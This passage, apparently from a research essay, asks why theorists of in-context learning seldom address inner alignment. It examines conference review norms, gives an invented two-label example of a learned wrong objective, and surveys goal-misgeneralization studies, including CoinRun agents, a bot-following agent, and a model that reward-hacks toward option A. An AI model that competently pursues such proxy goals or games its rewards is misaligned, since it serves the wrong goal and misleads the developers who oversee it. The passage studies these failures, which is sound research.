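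Safety research has also become more common in the rest of machine learning since the early papers on in-context learning. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences, including NeurIPS. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had a link to one of the safety organizations or funders on its list. A theorist is therefore much more likely to have a colleague who works on safety in 2026 than in 2022. The papers are spread unevenly across topics, however. Interpretability, which studies how networks work internally, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers across all years, while scheming and deception account for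 34.

The vocabulary problem also affects this count, because the classifier used only titles and abstracts. A paper that examined an inner objective closely but described it as an in-context loss could easily have ended up under general capabilities. The classifier could also have made the opposite error with a paper that used "mesa-optimizer" only as the name of a mechanism.

Citation counts would not fully solve this. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* leaves citation networks to future work. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social scientists of 200 influential safety papers, considered citations but chose co-authorship, partly because it is often unclear what a citation means. For example, the 2023 conference paper by von Oswald and colleagues cites Hubinger and colleagues but borrows only their term for an optimizer inside a network. A citation count would still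 record this as contact between the two communities.

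## The view that conference norms discourage the framing

A theorist who takes inner alignment seriously may still leave it out of a paper. Many theorists of in-context learning write for NeurIPS, ICML or the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where space is short and reviewers decide which papers get in. If reviewers give no credit for a paragraph on wrong objectives and might object to it, cutting it makes sense. On this view, the gap in the literature comes from the format of a conference paper and is weak evidence of what theorists think of mesa-optimizers.

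### How reviewers judge a theory paper

ICML's 2026 call for papers lists safety under "trustworthy machine learning", along with fairness, privacy, interpretability and robustness, and lists the theory of machine learning as a separate subject area. A proof about what an attention layer learns clearly belongs to theory, while an experiment on whether a network has the wrong objective would probably go under trustworthy machine learning. A paper can cover both, but ICML reviewers name their areas of expertise and bid for the papers they want to review. At NeurIPS, each area chair oversees the reviews for a batch of papers, which the conference tries to draw from a single subject area. A remark about inner alignment in a theory paper will therefore mostly reach other theorists, who may never have heard of it.

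For 2026, NeurIPS also has authors choose one of five contribution types, including "Theory". Reviewers score every paper on quality, clarity, significance and originality, but interpret these differently for each type. For a theory paper, quality mainly means that the proofs are correct, and reviewers must not mark a paper down for lacking experiments. Clarity includes explaining the intuition behind a proof. A paper can be significant for introducing a useful new definition or making progress on a problem others have studied, and original for using a new proof technique.

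Reviewers also judge a paper's assumptions partly by the norms of the existing literature. This favours theorists who take the objective as given. If earlier papers assumed that the network should minimize a squared error, a new paper can assume it too, and reviewers have little reason to ask for a justification.

The 2024 NeurIPS paper by Zheng and colleagues predates the contribution types but fits them well. They pose two precise questions, present their main theorem as the first of its kind for transformers trained to predict the next item, and explain why the proof was harder than earlier ones. They also report a clean negative result. When the first item of each sequence comes from a normal distribution and the training sequences are long, the trained layer's predictions are on average a fifth of the correct value, however long the prompt is.

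A reviewer can check that result line by line. A claim that the layer has the wrong objective would be much harder to check, because the reviewer would first have to accept a definition of "objective", and even alignment researchers disagree about whether such a layer has one. Including the claim would do little to raise the paper's scores and might lower its quality score.

Theorists must also avoid claiming too much. NeurIPS requires authors to state in a checklist whether a paper's main claims match its results, including how far those results are likely to generalize. A paper that takes only a few sentences to get from results on a single linear layer to conclusions about dangerous AI systems could easily fail that test.

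The table compares the two conferences' rules on space and social consequences for 2026.

| Rule | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Main text when submitted | 9 pages | 8 pages |
| Main text after acceptance | 10 pages | 9 pages |
| Separate impact statement | Optional | Compulsory |
| Discussion of impact counts towards the page limit | Yes | No |
| Appendices count towards the page limit | No | No |

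Authors can save space by moving long proofs to an appendix, but ICML lets reviewers decide whether to read it, so anything that might persuade a reviewer has to be in the main text. An aside on inner alignment takes space there that could go to the intuition behind a theorem or a comparison with earlier work.

### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every submission to include a statement of its potential broader impact, both good and bad. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) called this a novel governance initiative and drew lessons for it from older ones, such as the institutional review boards that approve research on human subjects.

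The rule gave theorists an obvious place to mention learned optimizers, and the statement didn't count towards the page limit. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos studied a sample of the 2020 statements using qualitative thematic analysis, which means they read the texts closely and grouped what they found into themes. The areas of impact they identified included bias, the environment, labour and privacy. This method shows what kinds of consequences authors thought of, but it is much less suited to estimating how many theorists wrote that their work had no consequences, which is the figure that would matter most here.

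Brown and colleagues published their GPT-3 paper at the same conference. Their section on broader impacts covers misuse, bias and energy use, but not inner alignment. Requiring an impact statement evidently isn't enough to make authors discuss inner alignment, even when their paper is about a model that learns from its prompt.

After one year, the conference's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), replaced the separate, compulsory statement with a checklist that also covered limitations, reproducibility and ethics. They explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. Authors could now discuss potential negative impacts anywhere in the paper, and answering "no" or "n/a" to a question was not grounds for rejection.

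The change also meant that such a discussion took space from the rest of the paper, because it now counted toward the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to prioritize social impacts when using the extra page, but a theorist could still use it for another theorem. NeurIPS still had the same rule in 2025.

Zheng and colleagues and the other theorists who used the word "mesa-optimization" between 2022 and 2024 wrote after this change. By 2024, a paragraph about wrong objectives would have displaced other material in a NeurIPS paper, which it would not have done in 2020.

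The checklist's guidance for 2026 is especially lenient towards theory. NeurIPS expects many papers to be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications", and asks authors to point out harmful applications only if they see a "direct path" to them. In its example, a paper that improves an image generator might mention deepfakes, but one that develops a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks need not mention that the algorithm could help people train deepfake generators faster. Zheng and colleagues may simply have been answering a similarly worded question when they wrote that they saw no "direct social impact".

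ICML still requires an impact statement, and its rule is worded almost the same as the one NeurIPS used in 2020. It refers authors to a post written for that year's NeurIPS for advice. It also supplies two sentences that authors may copy if the consequences of their work are the well-established ones for machine learning research. According to these sentences, the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors can therefore meet the requirement without thinking about the consequences of their work, although ICML encourages them to consider whether something deserves more discussion.

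ICML's *Research Ethics* adds that some risks "may fall outside the reasonable scope of the research", particularly when people apply general-purpose methods in unforeseeable or speculative ways. Authors need not address such risks comprehensively. A reviewer could easily put mesa-optimization in this category, since the systems people worry about are far more capable than a transformer that performs linear regression.

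These rules officially allow theorists to leave out remote risks, but they don't forbid anyone to discuss them. Parts of the guidance even fit inner alignment rather well. The NeurIPS checklist asks authors to consider harms that could arise when people use a technology as intended but it gives incorrect results, and a network with a proxy objective could cause that kind of harm. But the listed examples concern only disinformation, surveillance, fairness, privacy and security, so an author who works through the list will probably think about those.

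### What reviewers have written

The best evidence would be the peer reviews. If conference norms discouraged the framing, some reviewers should have asked authors to remove a passage about risk, or complained that it was speculative. NeurIPS makes the reviews of accepted papers public on OpenReview, and the conference page for the paper by Zheng and colleagues links to that site. However, searches for the reviews of the mesa-optimization papers found none that would open, so what those reviewers asked for is unknown here.

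The reviews of an earlier paper offer some indirect evidence. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many related prediction and bandit tasks and compared them with Bayes-optimal agents, which make the best possible use of their observations, given how likely each task is. The two kinds of agent behaved alike and had a similar computational structure. Mikulik had also co-authored the 2019 paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimization".

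So someone who certainly knew about inner alignment was studying learned algorithms inside trained networks, and the paper appeared at the one NeurIPS that required an impact statement. Its abstract still uses only the vocabulary of meta-learning, as we would expect if researchers adapt their language to the venue. But the result is also complete without the alignment terms, because the networks were close to optimal on their tasks and the paper had no wrong objective to report.

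One reviewer valued the paper for bringing a "very simple (but important) idea" from another community to meta-learning researchers, most of whom the reviewer thought had not known about it. A theorist who introduced inner alignment to the same readers might hope for a similar response.

In the meta-review, which summarizes the reviews and recommends a decision, the area chair noted that all the reviewers were positive, but the chair doubted the significance of results on synthetic data. The chair understood why the researchers needed tasks with a known best answer, but thought such tasks "seem fundamentally different from problems of real significance". The chair still recommended accepting the paper.

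This objection was to the toy tasks, and theorists of in-context learning depend on such tasks too. An author who expects it may keep to modest claims and avoid mentioning advanced AI. Or they could use inner alignment to explain why a toy network matters, just as Zheng and colleagues used the success of large transformers to motivate their theorems. The reviews of one paper from 2020 can't show which response is more common.

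### What the rules leave open

Conferences have repeatedly accepted papers that use the alignment vocabulary. Von Oswald and colleagues added "mesa-optimizers" to the abstract of their paper on gradient descent between the first preprint and the ICML version. If ICML's norms discouraged the word, it should not have appeared in that version. NeurIPS accepted a paper with "Mesa-Optimization" in the title, and ICLR published *MesaNet* in 2026, in which von Oswald and colleagues relate the network's inner objectives to the work of Hubinger and colleagues.

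Defenders of the explanation can answer that reviewers accept the word because it has become the name of a mechanism, and would react differently to the worry behind it. Raventós and colleagues briefly mention possible harm in the first paragraph of their paper, and NeurIPS still accepted it in 2023, which is evidence against this answer. A longer discussion of the danger might have met more resistance.

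NeurIPS and ICML also tell reviewers to reward rather than punish authors for being open about limitations and possible negative impacts. Reviewers may ignore this instruction, or follow it and still give the paper a low score for significance. But an author who worries about a hostile review can at least point to the rule in the response.

A short passage on inner alignment also takes up little space. At roughly 600 words to a page of plain text, a 100-word paragraph fills a sixth of a page, or about 2% of a nine-page paper. At ICML in 2026, it doesn't count toward the page limit if it goes in the impact statement, where it can replace the two ready-made sentences. Accepted papers at both conferences also get an extra page for the final version. By then the reviewers have made their recommendations, and ICML lets authors make their own improvements as long as the essential content stays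 the same. An author worried about the reviewers' reaction could add the paragraph at that stage with little risk.

The rule that a paper's claims must match its results also leaves some room for the framing. NeurIPS allows authors to describe "aspirational goals" as motivation if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve them. A theorist could write that the long-term aim is to find out whether learned optimizers pursue the right objective, and that the theorem covers only a single layer.

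The page limit and impact statement in the call for papers don't apply to preprints, which researchers can post online without review. Von Oswald and colleagues made their offer to safety researchers in a preprint, and no conference required them to remove it later. Zhang and colleagues had plenty of room in their 55-page journal article, but they still treated their layer's errors on larger inputs as a failure of robustness.

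One weakness of this comparison is that many preprints are drafts of conference papers, which both NeurIPS and ICML allow authors to post during review. A theorist who intends to submit a paper in a few weeks is unlikely to write a longer, more speculative version for the preprint. Authors can also carry habits they learn from conferences into their journal articles. But if the explanation relies on such habits, it is no longer about the rules, and it becomes hard to distinguish from the view that theorists are mainly interested in capability.

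The biggest problem with this explanation is that the rules on impact concern the consequences of research, whereas inner alignment is also a technical question about what a network optimizes. A paper can examine that question without making any claims about society. For example, the layer that Zhang and colleagues analysed can be described as exactly minimizing a proxy for the squared error on the prompt. A theorist could prove when the proxy and the squared error have the same minimum and how far apart their minima can be. Reviewers could judge this small proposition and its short proof like any other, and the work would need no impact statement.

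The 2026 criteria might even favour such work. NeurIPS lists new definitions and frameworks among the things that make a theory paper significant, because good abstractions give researchers "a new vocabulary to study emerging technologies and problems". A rigorous definition of a mesa-objective for a trained transformer would fit. Conference rules can therefore help explain why theorists write so little about the dangers of mesa-optimization, but they don't explain well why so few have tested what objective an inner optimizer has.

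The conferences also accept safety research, which has grown rapidly there since 2019. ICML has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. Reviewers judge whether the argument is compelling, whether or not they agree with it, and the organizers state that "controversial topics are welcome". An alignment researcher can submit a paper to this track arguing that theorists should study inner objectives.

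Separate tracks and subject areas may nevertheless help to keep theoretical work on in-context learning apart from arguments about risk. A theorist can reasonably leave those arguments to the people who write for the safety track, so the conference publishes both, but in different papers with different reviewers. This would explain the pattern in the literature better than hostility to safety would.

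Some pressure may also be informal. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't", which benefits more mainstream work. Safety research was much less common at these conferences in 2022 than in 2026, so researchers writing the early papers had more reason to expect an unsympathetic reviewer. That expectation may have mattered more than anything in the written guidance, but its strength can't be judged from the 2026 rules.

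Part of this is now easier to test because, for papers accepted in 2026, ICML publishes the version first submitted, the reviews, the authors' replies and the final text. If reviewers persuade theorists not to discuss inner alignment, some first versions should contain passages on it that are missing from the final text, with a review that explains why. This comparison would not detect passages that authors never wrote because they expected objections, and learning about those would require asking the authors.

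## Whether an in-context learner can pursue the wrong objective

The standard regression task gives a network almost no proxy objective to learn, but a small change to the task makes one possible. If a network can then optimize well for the wrong objective, inner alignment applies to in-context learners, and the problem was absent from the early papers only because of the tasks they used.

### Two labels that agree in training

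The following example is an invented illustration and doesn't come from any paper. Each example in a prompt has an input $x$ and two labels, $u$ and $v$. The developers want the network to predict $u$, but the two labels are equal in every training prompt. The network fits a line to a mixture of them by minimizing

$$L_a(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w x_i - [a u_i + (1-a) v_i]\big)^2$$

The number $a$ is part of the network's weights, so it stays fixed after training. As long as $u$ and $v$ are equal, the mixture equals $u$ for any $a$, so every value of $a$ gives the same training loss.

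Now suppose the labels differ in a test prompt, with $u = 2x$ and $v = -x$. The mixture becomes $(3a - 1)x$, and the network fits it exactly.

| $a$ | Fitted slope | Inner loss | Prediction at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three networks solve their least-squares problem perfectly, but only the one with $a = 1$ gives the intended answer, 2.

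A small change would make the hand-built attention layer behave this way. The −1 entry in its value matrix, which multiplies the answer, would become two entries, $-a$ for $u$ and $-(1-a)$ for $v$. The value of $a$ would then determine which objective the network optimizes, and the step size and number of layers would determine how well it does so.

Training does not favor the right $a$. If it adjusts separate weights $p$ for $u$ and $q$ for $v$, gradient descent always changes both by the same amount because the labels are equal. Their sum reaches 1, but their difference stays the same. Weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a slope of 0.8 on the test prompt. Weights that start at 0.1 and 0.3 give a slope of 0.2. The network's objective then depends on its random starting weights.

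Nothing in the training data showed that $u$ was the label that mattered, so someone could object that −1 isn't a mistake. The same objection would apply to the small mazes, which didn't show whether the end or the arrow mattered. In both cases, the developers know what they want, but training doesn't convey it.

In this situation, better optimization can make the answer worse. For example, the network with $a = 0$ fits the points (1, −1) and (2, −2), but the intended answer at $x = 3$ is 6. One gradient step of size 0.2 gives a slope of −0.5 and a prediction of −1.5. A step of size 0.4 reaches the minimum of the inner loss, with a slope of −1 and a prediction of −3, which is further from 6. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about agents that plan. If an agent has learned a biased model of reward, a more accurate model of its environment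 helps it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

This suggests a way to tell why a published failure occurred. If further optimization would bring the network to the right answer, the optimizer was too weak. If the network would instead settle on a wrong answer, the objective is at fault.

### A wrong target or a weak optimizer

The test gives a fairly clear result for the networks of von Oswald and colleagues that paired the wrong neighbours in regression prompts. With $n$ examples, they fitted $n$ genuine pairs and $n - 1$ false ones. In the experiments, the inputs were random vectors with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the correct matrix $W$ changed their direction but not their length. For a long prompt, least squares on all the pairs therefore gives roughly

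$$\Phi \approx \frac{nW + 0}{n + n} = \frac{W}{2}$$

The false pairs add nothing to the numerator on average, because each input is unrelated to the answer before it, but they double the denominator. An exact solver would therefore return half the correct value, and adding layers or examples would not help.

Von Oswald and colleagues ran such a solver as a control, fitting a linear model to the same neighbouring pairs by least squares. Its error curve was similar to the networks', including the early rise. Least squares finds the best linear fit to the pairs it is given, so the fault must lie in the pairs. They call the result "sub-optimal", a term that covers both a poor search and a poor target.

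The one-layer transformer of Zheng and colleagues fails in the other way. On normally distributed data, its predictions average a fifth of the correct value because a single step size has to suit every sequence.

Take the case of one variable. Each item is the previous one multiplied by a number $\lambda$ of size 1, so all the items in a sequence are as large as the first one, $x$. One gradient step from zero gives an estimate of $c x^2 \lambda$, where $c$ is the step size that training has fixed. The estimate is right only if $c x^2 = 1$, but $x$ varies from sequence to sequence. Training picks the best compromise:

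$$c = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}\big[(c x^3 - x)^2\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3}{15} = \frac{1}{5}$$

for a normal distribution with a variance of 1. If the items have a size of 1, the layer predicts a fifth of the correct value. At a size of 2 it predicts four fifths, and at a size of 3 it overshoots to nine fifths. Large sequences dominate the squared error, so the step size suits them better than typical ones.

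Zheng and colleagues also prove exactly when the layer predicts correctly. The condition holds, for example, when the first item has a single non-zero entry of fixed size, because one step size then works for every sequence. In simulations with 10,000 sequences, the layer recovered sequences of this kind and failed on the normally distributed ones, as the theorems imply.

Repeating the optimization step would mostly fix this failure. On a sequence with items of size 1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so ten steps reach 89% of the right value. The inner loss has its minimum in the right place, so the failure comes from a weak optimizer, not a wrong objective. Zheng and colleagues also treat it this way and write that more complex models can solve the problem.

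Another of their results is harder to classify because it does not establish what the layer minimizes. If every sequence starts with the same vector of ones, training does not generally lead to plain gradient descent on the least-squares loss. They conjecture that the layer instead performs preconditioned gradient descent, which transforms the gradient before taking a step.

### Agents that head for the wrong place

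Alignment researchers have studied the difference between weak optimization and wrong goals mainly in reinforcement learning. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" when a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

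They also built mazes based on a suggestion by Hubinger. In one version, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked its way. Pursuing colour and pursuing shape fit the training data equally well, as $u$ and $v$ do in the invented example, but the agent consistently chose colour.

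Even parts of one agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent consists of a critic, which estimates how good a situation is, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave the highest value to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor walked through it in all 114 trials and kept going right. Apparently the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

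More varied training made goal misgeneralization much rarer, even when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines cases where situations that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one are even rarer. It proves that ordinary training, which maximizes average reward, can leave the wrong goal in place if these situations are rare enough.

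The two-label example shows why. Suppose one training prompt in 10,000 has $u = 2x$ and $v = -x$, with a query at $x = 1$. The network with $a = 0$ is off by 3 on that prompt, a squared error of 9, but this adds only 0.0009 to its average loss. Training that stops slightly short of the minimum may never remove this error. The paper instead proposes minimizing the largest shortfall in any situation, which here would be 9. In its experiments, this made agents more robust, although they still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

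*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point formally. It defines an environment as ambiguous when it doesn't distinguish between goals, and proves that an agent trained in an ambiguous environment may learn the wrong goal. It is harder to predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict this from an agent's training history, by offering trained agents two objects and recording how often they choose each.

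These experiments are only indirect evidence about in-context learning. The CoinRun agents were feedforward networks with no memory of earlier frames, so they couldn't learn while playing. Langosco and colleagues also state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, since an agent can head for the wrong place out of a fixed habit, without any inner search.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that is much closer to an in-context learner, because it learned a new task from its observations in each episode. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with every episode. During training, it was often accompanied by a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had left.

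The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed the bot and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

This is good evidence that a system can learn quickly within an episode and use what it learns for the wrong purpose. It is weaker evidence of the mechanism, because Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour and do not require the system to represent a goal internally, whereas the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer does. Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization.

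### Prompts that fit more than one task

A prompt can also create the ambiguity without any change to the weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, a prompt with ten sample dialogues about sums such as $x + y - 3$. Every sum had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before giving the answer.

Gopher correctly handled new sums with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied. Its arithmetic was correct throughout. The examples in the prompt fit two rules, to ask for whatever is missing or to ask at least one question before answering. Gopher's behaviour matched the second, even though the prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, which should have ruled that rule out.

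More recent experiments show what such choices depend on. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of two kinds of regression task. In one kind, every input variable could affect the answer, and in the other, only half could. They then gave the transformers prompts that rules of both kinds fit perfectly.

The same conflict appears in a smaller version with three input variables, where the simple tasks use only the first. Suppose the prompt gives the answer 2 for the inputs (1, 1, 0) and 4 for (2, 0, 1). The simple rule has slopes of 2, 0 and 0. Among the rules that use all three variables, the one with the smallest slopes has about 1.67, 0.33 and 0.67. Both rules fit the examples exactly, but for the query (3, 0, 0) the simple rule predicts 6 and the other predicts 5.

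The trained transformers came closer to the simple rule. This is the right choice on the training distribution, because a task that used all the variables would rarely produce data that half of them could explain. The preference also depended on training, since Deora and colleagues found that transformers trained only on the more complex tasks did not have it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports a related result for prompts whose examples fit three tasks equally well, so only the instructions identify the task. The same small architecture learned to treat repeated instructions as one piece of evidence or as several, depending on the correlations in its training data.

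Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on strings of ones and zeros. In the examples, the label matched both the first digit and the majority of three other digits. When these two rules gave different answers for the query, GPT-4 generally copied the first digit. It could follow the majority rule when the examples required it, so it favored copying but was not limited to it. Someone who intended the majority rule would have received wrong answers with no sign that anything was wrong.

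When a prompt is ambiguous, it is debatable whether a plausible guess counts as a wrong objective. The clearest evidence comes from prompts that included examples contradicting the proxy. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to classify birds in photographs from up to 512 labelled examples in the prompt. Their dataset, Waterbirds, mostly shows waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. In about 10% of the prompt examples, the background did not match the type of bird.

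When the researchers trained a transformer in the usual way, it memorized the task and ignored the prompt, so it did no better with 512 examples than with 2. They solved this by shuffling the image features differently in every prompt. To discourage the network from using the background, they also scored it on queries in which background and bird were unrelated. The resulting network did well on Waterbirds and kept most of its accuracy when they swapped the two labels, so it was learning from the examples.

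They then tested it on a version of the dataset with a much stronger background signal. The network classified 100% of the birds on their usual background correctly and 0% of the others. A network that had stopped working would have scored around 50% on both groups. So this one was classifying the background perfectly, even though the prompt included birds on the other background with their correct labels.

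Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to ignore one particular background feature rather than to detect misleading features in general. After training on many tasks with different misleading features, the network generalized to new tasks of the same kind. It still failed completely on the strong version of Waterbirds, where conventional methods gave meaningful results with 32 or more examples. The bias toward certain proxies was therefore in the learning procedure itself, not just in one classifier it produced.

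### Language models and gradient descent

The tests on Gopher and GPT-4 measure behaviour. To show that a language model has a wrong inner objective in the 2019 sense, researchers would first have to find an inner objective. The obvious candidate is the loss in some form of gradient descent, but the evidence for this is weak.

Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal activity in much the same way as training its weights further on those examples (fine-tuning). *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a model of 1.3 billion weights. The similarity score is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

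They found that the original calculation inflated the score because Dai and colleagues had rescaled all the activity to the same length before taking the differences. Suppose the original activity has a length of 1, and two unrelated random changes each have a squared length of 3. Both results then have a length of 2, and rescaling them to 1 leaves some of the original activity in both differences, so the score is 0.25 instead of 0. Without the rescaling, the average similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning was only about 0.10.

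Untrained models scored about as well as trained ones on similarity to fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, a model with random weights scored 0.09 and the trained model 0.05. On a measure based on attention patterns, the trained model was ahead on some datasets and level or slightly behind on others. A model with random weights can't learn from examples, so Deutch and colleagues argue that its similarity to fine-tuning cannot come from learned mesa-optimization, a concept for which they cite Hubinger and colleagues. They restrict this conclusion to the claim that a language model imitates fine-tuning of its own weights, whereas the toy experiments concern a small model that the network builds from the prompt.

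Shen and colleagues distinguish the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent from the claim that the weights of any naturally trained language model do. The hand-built layer proves the first claim, but it is an awkward model of naturally trained weights, partly because it divides the step size by the number of examples, which makes no sense for a prompt without any. When they compared LLaMA-7B's outputs after in-context learning and after fine-tuning, the two methods had changed the model's predictions differently. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

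Later papers do connect prompts to weight updates exactly, but we can learn little about goals from this connection. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that a suitable change to a transformer block's weights can replace the context without changing the block's output. For example, suppose attention passes on 1 without the context and 1.5 with it, and the next weight is 2. The outputs are then 2 and 3. Raising the weight to 3 gives an output of 3 without the context.

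*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends this to the architectures of Llama and Gemma, and writes the changes as gradient steps on a loss. But the changes differ for each token and do not combine into one update that works for every query. The underlying algebra would also hold for random weights, so researchers can write down such a loss for any network, and it can't show what a particular network is trying to achieve. Nostalgebraist's charge of vacuity seemed too strong for the trained attention layer but fits much better here.

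Training can still give a language model a proxy objective that shows in its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model received rewards for correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but the correct answer was always option A. The model learned to aim for option A, although every reward and every fact in its training data was correct. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. It isn't a case of in-context learning, though, because training produced the proxy by changing the model's weights.

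### Whether "shortcut learning" is enough

Machine learning researchers already call most of these failures shortcuts, such as when a network uses the background to classify birds or looks for answers in position A. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention the reliability and safety of language models in their impact statement, but they describe their results in terms of spurious features, and the alignment vocabulary would have added nothing to their experiments.

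Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, go further by proposing to "reduce alignment to generalization". They treat even a cow detector that relies on grass, the classic example of a shortcut, as an alignment problem. They represent what developers want as a large collection of requirements, each with its own loss, data and acceptable error. Alignment then means that a model trained on some requirements also meets the others. In the two-label example, the requirement to predict $u$ when the labels differ would be missing from training.

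This lets researchers measure alignment with ordinary statistics. According to one of their theorems, 3,506 newly drawn requirements with ten examples each, plus an equal number of examples from the training requirements, are enough to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only the collection from which the requirements are drawn. If that collection left out prompts with different labels, the test would miss the problem.

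Shah and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralization is a type of robustness problem, but treat it separately because competently pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than acting incompetently. In their sphere task, an agent that does nothing scores about zero, while one that follows the wrong bot collects penalties. The usual remedies may also make the problem worse, as with the network that got further from 6 by optimizing better.

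Langosco and colleagues concede that capability and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. An image classifier has no obvious division between a part that sets the goal and a part that pursues it. For such networks, "shortcut learning" may well be the better term.

In-context regression is a partial exception, because the network first assembles the pairs to fit and then fits them. Researchers can tell which step went wrong, and the repairs differ. More layers would help the transformer that predicts a fifth of the right value. They would only bring the network with the false pairs closer to half the right answer, and that network needed a separator between its examples instead. To find that repair, von Oswald and colleagues had to notice that the network was solving the wrong problem well, but they could do so without the term "inner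 alignment".

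## What happens when safety researchers study the same models

Some researchers who study in-context learning work on AI safety or give safety as a reason for their research. Their papers help distinguish between the four explanations, because at least some of these researchers knew the 2019 argument and took it seriously. If they also leave out inner alignment, ignorance and indifference can't be the whole cause. Something they share with other theorists must also contribute, such as their tasks, their research questions or where they publish.

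### Networks trained to be good learners

Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, is the clearest example of a safety researcher who studied the same models. He and his colleagues at DeepMind compared meta-trained recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in episodes of 20 steps. In one task, the network predicts the tosses of a coin whose bias changes with every episode. The best possible predictor only has to keep count of the heads and tails in that episode.

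The researchers compared the two kinds of agent's memories as well as their predictions. They trained a small extra network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, then checked whether the translated memory led to the same outputs. Translating the trained network's memory into the ideal agent's worked very well. The reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained network also keeps track of order. It may store heads-tails and tails-heads as two different memories, while the ideal agent stores them as one, so the translator can't recover the order from the ideal agent's memory.

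This method could be useful for inner alignment, since two agents may behave alike and still compute different things. Mikulik and colleagues hoped it would let researchers sort agents into equivalent groups and safely apply findings about one agent to the rest of its group. But the comparison used episodes from the training tasks, so it would miss a difference that appears only in unfamiliar situations. Mikulik and colleagues say the main difficulty in scaling the method up is making the test episodes cover enough of what an agent might experience.

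The paper's introduction lists safety among the reasons for the work, and its broader impact statement calls understanding advanced AI essential for deploying it safely. But the paper doesn't mention mesa-optimization or proxy objectives, and its 69 references don't include the 2019 paper. The researchers can't have left these ideas out through ignorance, but the tasks could explain the omission, since the networks came close to the best solution. The researchers ask what training produces when it misses the best solution, but leave the "kind of suboptimal solutions" to further study. Someone concerned with inner alignment would add that a network can miss the best solution because it pursues a different goal.

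A later paper on such agents, *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), lists "AI safety" among its keywords but addresses a different problem. A Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if it knew exactly how uncertain it should be. Two of the coin tasks from 2020 show how this can go wrong. In one, every bias is equally likely, and after two heads in two tosses, the best estimate of the chance of a third is 3/4. In the other, most coins favour tails, so the best estimate after the same tosses is 3/8. A network trained on the second task and tested on the first would update correctly from the wrong starting assumption. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* trains agents to be cautious about unfamiliar uncertainty, which changes their attitude to risk but leaves open whether they have the right goal.

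### A warning from May 2019

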